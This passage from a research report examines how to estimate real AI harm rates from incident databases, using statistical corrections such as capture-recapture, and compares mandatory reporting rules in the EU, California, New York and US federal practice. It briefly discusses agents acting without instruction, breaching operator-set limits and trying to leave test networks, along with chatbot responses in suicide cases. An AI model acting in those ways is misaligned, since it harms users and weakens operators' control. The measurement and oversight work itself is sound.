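Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that any error from applying OpenAI's figures to other chatbots matters more as OpenAI's share of users falls, and that share fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. A rough check suggests that such an error could change how much harm per conversation fell, but probably not whether it fell. If 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on ChatGPT, and other chatbots still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would be about 43%, which is still 29% lower than in 2024.

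More seriously, an average can improve while the most dangerous conversations do not. Models tend to respond worse in long conversations, and the people in the best-known suicide cases had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Many were teenagers, a group that uses companion apps such as Character.AI heavily, and OpenAI's figures don't cover those apps.

Exposure is easier to estimate for self-driving cars, but the figures are still rough. NHTSA's files contain 537 relevant crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. They calculated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the 49% estimate would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4, and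 using only the 68% estimate would put it at about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, although NHTSA's narrower reporting rules since June 2025 may explain part of the fall.

### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts the same correction for all frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). Its incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Its usage index averages user numbers, daily messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models, with spending counted twice. Most series start at 1 in 2023.

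By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. Leaving out any single series gives a ratio between 11.2% and 30.9%. Leaving out two series makes the ratio rise in only one of 36 combinations, and that combination has very little data for 2023.

This test would miss a bias that most of the series share. Even if AI was as harmful per use in 2025 as in 2023, the index could have fallen this far because the reporting probability dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level. That is a large drop for two years, but it is possible for a database like the AIID, whose small team of editors cannot process 19 times as many incidents when people use AI 19 times as much.

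The usage index may also grow faster than the opportunity for harm. Newer models often process a lot of text while working out a single answer, and Google's figures include the AI built into its ordinary searches.

The report compares incidents and use at the same company in only one case. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so moderation per message fell by only about 12%. A company that spends more on detection will find more violations, so the true rate may have fallen further. But the moderation figures also include content that OpenAI removed before it hurt anyone, so they are a poor measure of harm. The report claims only that use is growing much faster than incidents, and warns that three yearly data points cannot establish a statistically significant trend.

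### Estimating missing events from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many events no list recorded from how far two or more lists overlap. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch have tags. For two lists of incidents, the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

N is the total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both.

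Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 400, and 120 are in both. The second database therefore includes 40% of the incidents in the first. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is 1,000 (400 ÷ 0.4). Together the databases list 580 different incidents (300 + 400 − 120), so 420 would be missing from both.

The formula works only if being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other, every incident has some chance of appearing on each list, and the researcher can tell which entries describe the same incident. The table shows what the formula gives when one of these assumptions fails. The lists have 300 and 400 incidents in every row.

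| Situation | True total | Incidents found on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Both databases rely on the same newspapers | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| The researcher misses a quarter of the matches | 1,000 | 90 | 1,333 |
| Another 2,000 incidents never become public | 3,000 | 120 | 1,000 |

AI databases are most likely to have the problem in the second row. With 200 incidents on both lists, the estimate is 100 missing incidents, when the real number is 500. The three public databases probably share many of their sources, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They are therefore likely to miss the same incidents.

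Two databases with no common sources would still overlap too much if some incidents were far more conspicuous than others. Suppose 500 conspicuous incidents each have a 60% chance of appearing in each database, and 500 obscure ones each have a 4% chance. Each database would have about 320 incidents, with about 181 appearing in both. The estimated total would be about 566 instead of the true 1,000.

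The problem in the last row is worse, because nothing in the lists could reveal it. If no one outside the company that uses an unfair scoring model ever learns of it, its victims affect neither the lengths of the lists nor their overlap.

There seems to be no published count of the incidents that appear in both the AIID and AIM. Allmendinger and colleagues had to merge duplicates across the three databases, so a count should be feasible, but it would depend on many judgement calls. AIM often splits one event into several entries, and Paeth and colleagues found that some kinds of incident are hard to index at all because they are ambiguous.

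If a researcher found 120 shared incidents in lists of 300 and 400, it would be more honest to report a range than a single figure. The simple estimate would be 1,000 incidents, but if common sources had doubled the overlap, the true total would be 2,000, and if they had tripled it, 3,000. The simple estimate would then be a minimum, provided that the researcher had matched the entries correctly.

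### Migrant deaths and agent logs

More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow for some dependence between lists. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used one to study deaths at sea. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on this route between 2014 and 2025 that left 25,712 people dead or missing. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. International organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities 17% and governments 11%.

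Their model allows the lists to influence each other and the chance of a report to depend on the number of deaths. It puts the totals, with 95% probability, at 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The agency's records would then contain 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because the smallest incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded.

All four lists come from one agency's files, and staff who already had a UN report of a shipwreck may not have added a newspaper article about it. A file without an article therefore does not prove that the press ignored the event. These omissions make the lists overlap less than they should, which would tend to push the estimate up. A researcher could sort the AIID's news articles, court filings and company statements into lists in the same way, but its editors and contributors are no more likely than the agency's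 staff to have recorded every source.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on sessions where the true number of actions was known. Logs of what an AI agent does can lose records. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, partway through each run, shut down and restarted the programs that carried two of the logs. A third record contained only the final state of the system and the messages the agents had sent. Theodoro used the overlap between these records to estimate how many actions the agents had taken.

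The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% standard the study set in advance.

Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The two logs lost actions at the same time because the programs that carried them failed together. The final state missed actions for different reasons, such as when a later action overwrote them. The AIID and AIM are more like the two logs, since an incident that no newspaper covers is likely to be missing from both. Insurance claims or hospital files might make a better second list because they do not depend on journalists.

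Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss and found that the method could fail without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, the 95% interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. When records were matched by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the interval's success rate fell to 40% in one of two test environments. AI incidents have no common identifier, so anyone comparing databases would have to match them by description.

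### Using a random sample as the second list

Researchers can avoid the problem of dependent lists by creating one of the lists themselves. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, describe a design in which they draw a random sample from a complete register and check everyone in it. A person's chance of being in the sample has nothing to do with whether the existing list includes them. The total is then:

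N = cases on the existing list + (new cases in the sample ÷ share of the register sampled)

Ge and colleagues used this design to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in the Atlanta area. Reports from an existing surveillance system formed the first list. For the second, trained staff read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

A lender could do the same with automated refusals. Suppose it has refused 10,000 applicants and has a list of 50 unfair refusals found through complaints. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of the refusals and find 20 unfair ones that are not on the list. Since they checked a tenth of the cases, there are probably about 200 unlisted ones, for a total of about 250. The 95% range for the total, allowing for chance variation in the sample, is roughly 170 to 330, so complaints revealed somewhere between 15% and 30% of the unfair refusals.

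Some of the 50 complaints may be unjustified, and the sample can help correct for that too. If four of the five listed complaints in the sample are justified, the best estimate is 40 listed cases instead of 50, for a total of 240. Five complaints are too few for a precise adjustment, but the imprecision has little effect on the total because most of the cases are unlisted.

The design requires a complete register to sample from and reviewers who can recognise a harm from the file. Lenders and employers have such registers, but nobody has one of every use of AI in a country, so the method cannot correct the AIID as a whole.

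### Learning from repeat reports

Several reports of one event can also show how readily people report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) used this idea to study residents' complaints to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. If a neighbourhood sends in few complaints, either it has few fallen trees or its residents seldom report them. The number of people who report the same tree helps to distinguish the two.

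The first report establishes that the tree has fallen. The researchers then count further reports until an inspector visits, the city does the work, or a fixed period ends. The reporting rate is:

rate = repeat reports ÷ total time during which people could have sent them

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 reported fallen trees, and each neighbourhood's trees stay open to further reports for a total of 1,000 days. Over that time, residents of A send 200 additional reports and residents of B send 50. The rates are 0.2 and 0.05 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree waits an average of 5 days for its first report in A and 20 days in B.

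If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that nobody reports a tree within T days is e^(−rate × T). For trees that stay visible for 20 days, this chance is about 2% in A and 37% in B. The 100 trees reported in each would then represent about 102 fallen trees in A and 158 in B.

In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that people took 2.2 days to report a dangerous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Root damage to pavements or sewers, which is harder to spot, took 111 days to be reported in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, and reporting tended to be faster where residents were richer and more of them had degrees. They also checked the method on storm damage, where they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

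The calculation requires reports of the same event to be independent. New York's parks department supplied anonymised caller details so that the researchers could remove repeat calls from the same person. The researchers warn that the method does not work well for private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other.

The AIID has the repeat reports that this kind of correction needs, but they are not independent. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed had 4,743 reports between them, an average of nearly four repeats per incident. One person often submits most of the articles about an incident, and many articles may derive from the same lawsuit or press release.

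A researcher could keep only the reports from different submitters, since the database records who sent each one unless they chose to be anonymous. Few repeats would probably remain, because a handful of people submit most of the reports. Contributors can also see that an incident is already in the database, so they have less reason to report it again. A chatbot's bad answer may also have only one witness, unlike a fallen tree, which lies in the street until someone removes it.

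The method might work for faults that many people encounter separately. Liu and colleagues mention software bugs as a possible use. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to a common question for a month, and its provider kept every complaint with an anonymous user number, the provider could use repeat complaints to estimate how readily different groups of users report errors. The method would not work for unfair loan refusals, because each one affects a different applicant.

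### Modelling harm and reporting together

A hierarchical model estimates how many events happened and how many entered the record at the same time, often for hundreds of places. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used one to estimate how many cases of tuberculosis were missing from Brazil's official count. Their model has two layers:

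true count ~ Poisson(λ)

recorded count ~ Binomial(true count, π)

The first line means that the true number of cases in a region varies randomly around an average, λ. The second means that each case has a probability π of entering the record. The average recorded count is therefore π × λ, and we can estimate only this product from the records. An average of 200 recorded cases is equally consistent with 1,000 true cases and a 20% reporting probability or 400 true cases and a 50% reporting probability.

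Stoner and colleagues used outside information to separate how common the disease was from how fully it was reported. The World Health Organization had estimated from separate studies that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and the researchers used these estimates to set a likely range for the average reporting probability. To explain differences between 557 regions, they predicted how common the disease was from unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the Indigenous share of the population. They predicted reporting from the proportion of patients who began treatment within a day, as a sign of how well resourced the local programme was.

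Cases in regions with the slowest treatment were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as cases in regions with the fastest. The researchers concluded that tens of thousands of cases might be going unreported each year, and they used the model to identify where better surveillance would help most.

A badly wrong starting estimate of the reporting probability produces badly wrong corrected counts, especially if the researcher is too confident in it. The researcher also has to decide whether each variable affects harm or reporting, because the model cannot determine this. This could be difficult for AI, because a country with many technology journalists probably reports more of its incidents but may also have more technology companies and use more AI. If a researcher assumed that the number of journalists affected only reporting, the model could treat a real difference in harm as a difference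 in press coverage.

Complete counts from a few places reduce the uncertainty considerably. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding such counts improved the estimates more than starting with a more precise guess about reporting. For false citations in court filings, researchers could check random samples of filings from several countries and use the results to adjust estimates for other countries. The countries would have to be reasonably similar, and the results would apply only to courts.

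*Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) shows how to combine this kind of model with a correction for late reports. That would be useful for AI databases, whose latest months are always incomplete. But the delay correction estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive. Estimating harms nobody will ever report still requires some true counts or a credible outside estimate of the reporting probability.

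For most AI harms, nobody has an estimate comparable to Brazil's. If the reporting probability could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, 200 entries could represent anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000 harms. A more complicated model would not narrow that range by itself.

### When to give a range and when to abstain

A range is worth publishing if the analyst can defend both ends and it would help someone make a decision. A lender can conclude from an estimate of 170 to 330 unfair refusals that its complaints system misses most of them. A range of 1,000 to 20,000 harms may justify paying for a proper survey, but it cannot show whether one country is safer than another.

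Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurements, then estimates from partial sources, then expert judgement. They give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. When counting database matches, they also do not report a trend if either year has fewer than three matches. By that rule, the rise from 2 to 12 self-harm entries in the AIID does not establish a trend, and the case for one depends on the usage estimates.

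They also reached no verdict on three other questions:

- **Cyberattacks on large financial firms that use AI.** In one set of industry data, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers thought that the fall at large firms was probably noise. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there is no measure of exposure either.
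- **Wrongful arrests after a false face-recognition match.** Civil liberties groups and databases know of only a few cases a year. State and local police do most of the searches, and no national count of them exists.
- **Investment scams with fake videos or voices.** The 21 matching AIID entries for 2025 could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 people who lost money. Scammers do not report their failed attempts, and an older study suggests that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation.

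An analyst who cannot estimate the reporting probability can still calculate how much it would have to change to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the number of entries doubles while AI use stays the same. If the reporting probability has also doubled, harm has not increased, and such a doubling is easy to believe in a year when newspapers take a sudden interest in AI. A 20-fold rise in entries would be much harder to explain by changes in reporting, unless the database had also changed its methods.

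*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents but does not estimate how common such failures are. The largest group of entries comes from one independent research site, and companies with established disclosure programmes appear more often than others. Each entry counts once, whether it describes a single victim or a whole malware campaign. The paper therefore warns against using its counts to compare the risks of different companies' products or judge how well their safeguards work.

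## Which mandatory reporting rules would give reliable signals

A law can remove the need for many of the assumptions used in statistical corrections. It can require every company to count the same events and hand over its usage figures, and it can let inspectors look for events a company missed.

The number of reports is a reliable signal of harm only under four conditions. Companies must use the same definition of a reportable event. Outsiders must be able to check what share of these events companies report. Analysts need exposure data, such as the number of users or conversations. And the rules must stay the same from year to year, or change in ways that analysts can correct for.

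A mandatory reporting rule can give a reliable signal even if companies don't report most of their incidents, as long as somebody can measure the share they do report. If inspections show that companies report 40% of their incidents, 200 reports mean about 500 incidents.

### Europe's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

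The amended AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a provider 15 days to report an incident from when the provider or deployer learns of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, so reporting depends on the provider attributing the harm to its own product. If a recruitment program rejects unusually many older applicants, the provider may decide that the employer's settings were responsible and report nothing. The American order on car crashes avoids this problem by requiring companies to report a qualifying crash whenever the automated system was on.

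In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the EU's rules on high-risk AI, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incident reporting, is not on the list of postponed provisions, and most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But the provisions that define a high-risk system are on the list, so Article 73 will probably have little effect until they apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers agreed to delay.

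Systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As companies replace old software, Article 73 will cover more systems each year, so reports will probably increase even if AI causes no more harm than before.

The definition also varies by industry. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that another law covers technical failures at financial firms, so these firms have to report AI incidents under the Act only if they involve fundamental rights. A similar exception applies to medical devices, so if an AI system injures a patient, the report will normally go through the older device rules. A count of Article 73 reports will therefore make medical AI look safer than it is.

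Most reports go to an authority in the country where the incident happened. If the same company makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead. National authorities must tell the European Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could compile a European total. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Commission isn't required to combine or publish the reports.

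By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that the Act requires, according to Forkast. Even once all 27 have done so, they may apply the definition differently. Dutch organisations report 22 times as many data breaches per person as Belgian ones under the same rule.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

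*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of their recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. If the companies' reports had been complete, the Commission would presumably have known the number already.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal data leak. But if a company discovers alarming behaviour while testing a model, and no data leaked and no customer or investor was harmed, it may have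 no clear duty to tell the public.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires incident reporting, protects whistleblowers, and requires large developers to publish their safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the reporting duty covers every developer of a frontier model, whatever its size.

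Counting such catastrophes would reveal little for years. If they happened three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would still have none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Even with perfect reporting, a year without any shows only that the average is probably below three a year, which is little reassurance for events of that size. The law also covers some security breaches and losses of control, but the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its threshold.

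New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), California's law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

In October 2026, a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, these define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a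 control incident. These definitions fit the agent cases of 2026 much better than California's do, but companies don't have to follow them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count China among the places with a reporting mandate. A Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, found no mandates outside the EU, California and New York, probably because they don't regard illegal content as an AI incident. A count of Chinese reports would depend on what the government forbids chatbots to say, so it isn't comparable with a European count of injuries. Lawmakers in Brazil and Canada have also proposed reporting duties.

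| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases deployers | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish | Fines or other penalties under national law; the AI Office can fine companies it supervises |
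| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish | Fines from the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
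| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish individual reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal practices | Developers that choose to take part | Control incidents and near misses | No fixed number of days | Three federal agencies | No duty to publish | None |

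The next table judges the same rules by the four conditions for a reliable signal.

| Rule | One definition | Checkable share of incidents | Exposure data | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | On paper, with exceptions for some industries | Authorities can inspect, but need not measure what companies missed | No usage figures required | Poor while new systems replace exempt ones |
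| EU, Article 55 | Yes, but companies have to interpret it | The Commission can demand documents and test models | No usage figures required | Fairly good since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, but few events qualify | No routine check | No usage figures required | The state may change which companies it covers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | No routine check | No usage figures required | Unknown until it starts |
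| US federal practices | Clear for control incidents | No outside check | No usage figures required | The White House is still designing its own process |

All five lack exposure data, the easiest of the four for companies to provide.

### Thresholds and near misses

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. These are case studies, so they are more useful for showing how a design can fail than for measuring how much a particular rule helps.

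A small exemption can remove a large class of events from the record. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the data was encrypted, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari which found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An exemption for AI incidents during testing would give companies a reason to classify an event as a test.

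Vaguely worded rules cause similar trouble. When the rules did not specify which safety documents carmakers had to give NHTSA, some companies denied that defects existed or sent confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

Near misses are useful because they are common, so engineers can learn from many of them without waiting for someone to get hurt. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. One estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event.

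Near misses can distort a count of incidents when the share that staff report changes. Suppose a company has two serious incidents and 600 near misses every year. If staff report 5% of the near misses in the first year and 10% in the second, near-miss reports rise from 30 to 60 although nothing has become more dangerous. A combined total would rise from 32 to 62, hiding the fact that serious incidents stayed at two. A regulator should therefore publish the two counts separately.

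Some near misses can be recorded without relying on anyone's willingness to report them. If a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test network, the firewall can log the attempt automatically. British Airways similarly used flight recorders to find events that crews had not mentioned. A company could report the number of blocked attempts per million test runs. It would also need to disclose any change to the firewall, since a stricter one would block more attempts.

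### A regulator or a neutral office

Reports can help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems do both, because the two purposes usually need opposite designs. Engineers are more candid with an office that cannot punish them, while a regulator can hold a company responsible only if it knows who did what.

American aviation separated the collection of incident reports from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed its voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

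American railways copied the scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they found it ineffective. A neutral recipient is therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

AI may be closer to railways than to aviation in this respect. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other programs, but AI developers have hardly any. Harm from general-purpose AI can occur in almost any industry, so no single group of experts would recognise all of it.

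A regulator can produce more reliable numbers because it can compel every company to report and inspect those that don't. But it may not always want more reports, since a large number can suggest it is doing its job badly.

The simplest solution is to have both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining these with public reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database because the law requires it. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers alongside its compulsory rules.

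AI companies could report serious incidents, as defined in the rules, to a regulator and near misses to a neutral office. Reporting a serious incident to the neutral office should not count as reporting it to the regulator, or companies would have a reason to choose the more lenient of the two.

### Confidentiality and safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that those who report early and honestly will not be punished on the basis of the report. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not demand the report as evidence. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but reports also rose after Denmark introduced such protection for air traffic controllers.

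The EU offers less protection. The Commission says a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that alone does not stop a regulator or plaintiff from using the facts in it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes full protection from liability that arises from taking part. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and gradually get it back for taking part in good faith.

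A safe harbour might protect a negligent company. Denmark's law dealt with this by excluding gross negligence. A safe harbour can also protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a victim can still sue using other evidence. This does little to help the victim if the company holds all the other evidence. The law should therefore require companies to keep the original logs and let courts order their release, even if the report itself is protected.

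Incidents are harder to count when reports are anonymous than when they are confidential. In confidential reporting, the recipient knows who the reporters are but does not tell anyone else. If two people report the same incident anonymously, the recipient may be unable to ask them whether they mean the same event.

A new safe harbour would also make incident counts from before and after it hard to compare, because reports would rise even if harm did not change. A regulator could reduce this problem by starting random inspections a year before the safe harbour, to measure the share of incidents reported before and after the change.

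### Deployers, users and whistleblowers

Providers often know less than users about the harm their systems do. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. A regulator that waits for complaints from the public will therefore miss most of them. The company that runs an AI app is in the retailer's position, and the underlying model's developer may be a different company that never hears of the problem.

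American aviation shows how well a system with many sources can work. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added information to another 7% that first came from elsewhere.

Uncertainty about the share of incidents reported matters much less when nearly all of them are. If that share were between 85% and 95%, 1,000 reports would mean between about 1,050 and 1,180 collisions. AI incidents are unlikely to be reported at such a high rate, because few of them leave evidence as obvious as a dent or a dead bird.

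The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected infringement, and EU whistleblower protection covers people who report one. The regulator can also compare users' complaints with the companies' reports, though this would reveal little about harms that neither users nor companies notice.

A single whistleblower can explain why hundreds of reports are missing, for example by revealing that managers classify every incident as a "product issue". But there will never be enough whistleblowers to count incidents from their disclosures alone.

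### Inspections that measure what companies missed

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The state has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a $1 million fine costs a company $50,000 on average, which is trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the law's wider disclosure duties.

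Besides catching offenders, inspectors who choose records at random can estimate the share of incidents that companies report, as federal inspectors did for American hospitals. Suppose they find 40 serious incidents in a random sample of an AI company's records, and the company had reported ten of them. The estimated share is 25%, with a 95% range of about 14% to 40%. If the company had filed 1,000 reports in total, it probably had about 4,000 incidents, with a range of roughly 2,500 to 7,000.

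That range is wide, but it is based on evidence the company did not select. Finding 40 incidents would be difficult. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to an incident, inspectors would have to examine about 4 million conversations. Software could screen them all, and people could read the ones it flagged, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate what it had missed.

The EU has many of the powers that reliable mandatory reporting would need. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, order a company to keep documents and appoint outside auditors. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations.

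But the law does not require either of them to inspect at random. It also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary, and a company might argue that a random sample of ordinary conversations exceeds that limit. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by removing names and working on the company's own computers.

### Zero returns and usage figures

A compulsory "nothing to report" return would make a company's silence easier to interpret. The regulator would know which companies accept that the law covers them, and a manager who signed a false return would find it harder to blame an oversight. None of the five rules in the tables appears to require one, and Wei and Heim's case studies do not test the idea, so its effect on honesty is uncertain.

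A report of zero incidents is more informative if the company also has to describe how thoroughly it searched. Suppose company A had 2 billion conversations in a quarter, reviewed a random 400,000 and found eight dangerous answers. That suggests about 40,000 dangerous answers overall, with a 95% range of about 17,000 to 79,000. Company B reviewed 500 conversations and found none, but up to about 0.6% of its conversations could still contain dangerous answers, which is 300 times A's estimated rate.

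A quarterly report could therefore be short. It would give the number of conversations or agent runs, the number the company reviewed at random, the failures it found and the serious complaints it received. Companies would need to list test runs separately from ordinary use, since the risks differ.

### Objections to wider reporting

Wider reporting could send a regulator more trivial cases than it can handle. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety problems. To manage the volume, a regulator could have staff read all reports of serious harm and a random one in 20 of the others, while software counts every report. In pesticide reporting systems, local offices pass information up through state and national ones, so national officials don't have to handle every case.

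Lawyers may also write the reports as defensively as possible. Firms that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, which does more damage than careful wording. Fixed questions help because it is harder to be vague about when an event happened than about what caused it. The AI Act also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect the investigation. Defensive wording is a greater problem for engineers, who need a frank account to learn from an incident, than for statisticians, who may need only its date and type.

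Publishing an incident report can help criminals if the report explains how to repeat an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely information to the right people in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Leading developers have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of its use are unclear.

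A regulator can publish the number of incidents and the amount of use each quarter while keeping the technical details private until the company has fixed the fault.

Smaller companies have a stronger objection to the cost of reporting. American cybersecurity rules are an example to avoid, with at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A single point of contact for AI incidents would help. The US Coast Guard already runs a similar service, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency.

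Exempting small companies completely would leave a gap in the figures. Instead, all of them could report deaths and serious injuries, and a random tenth could file the full return each year. Multiplying the results from that tenth by ten would estimate the total for all small companies, at about a tenth of the cost of full returns from all of them.

### The proposals from GovAI and Carnegie

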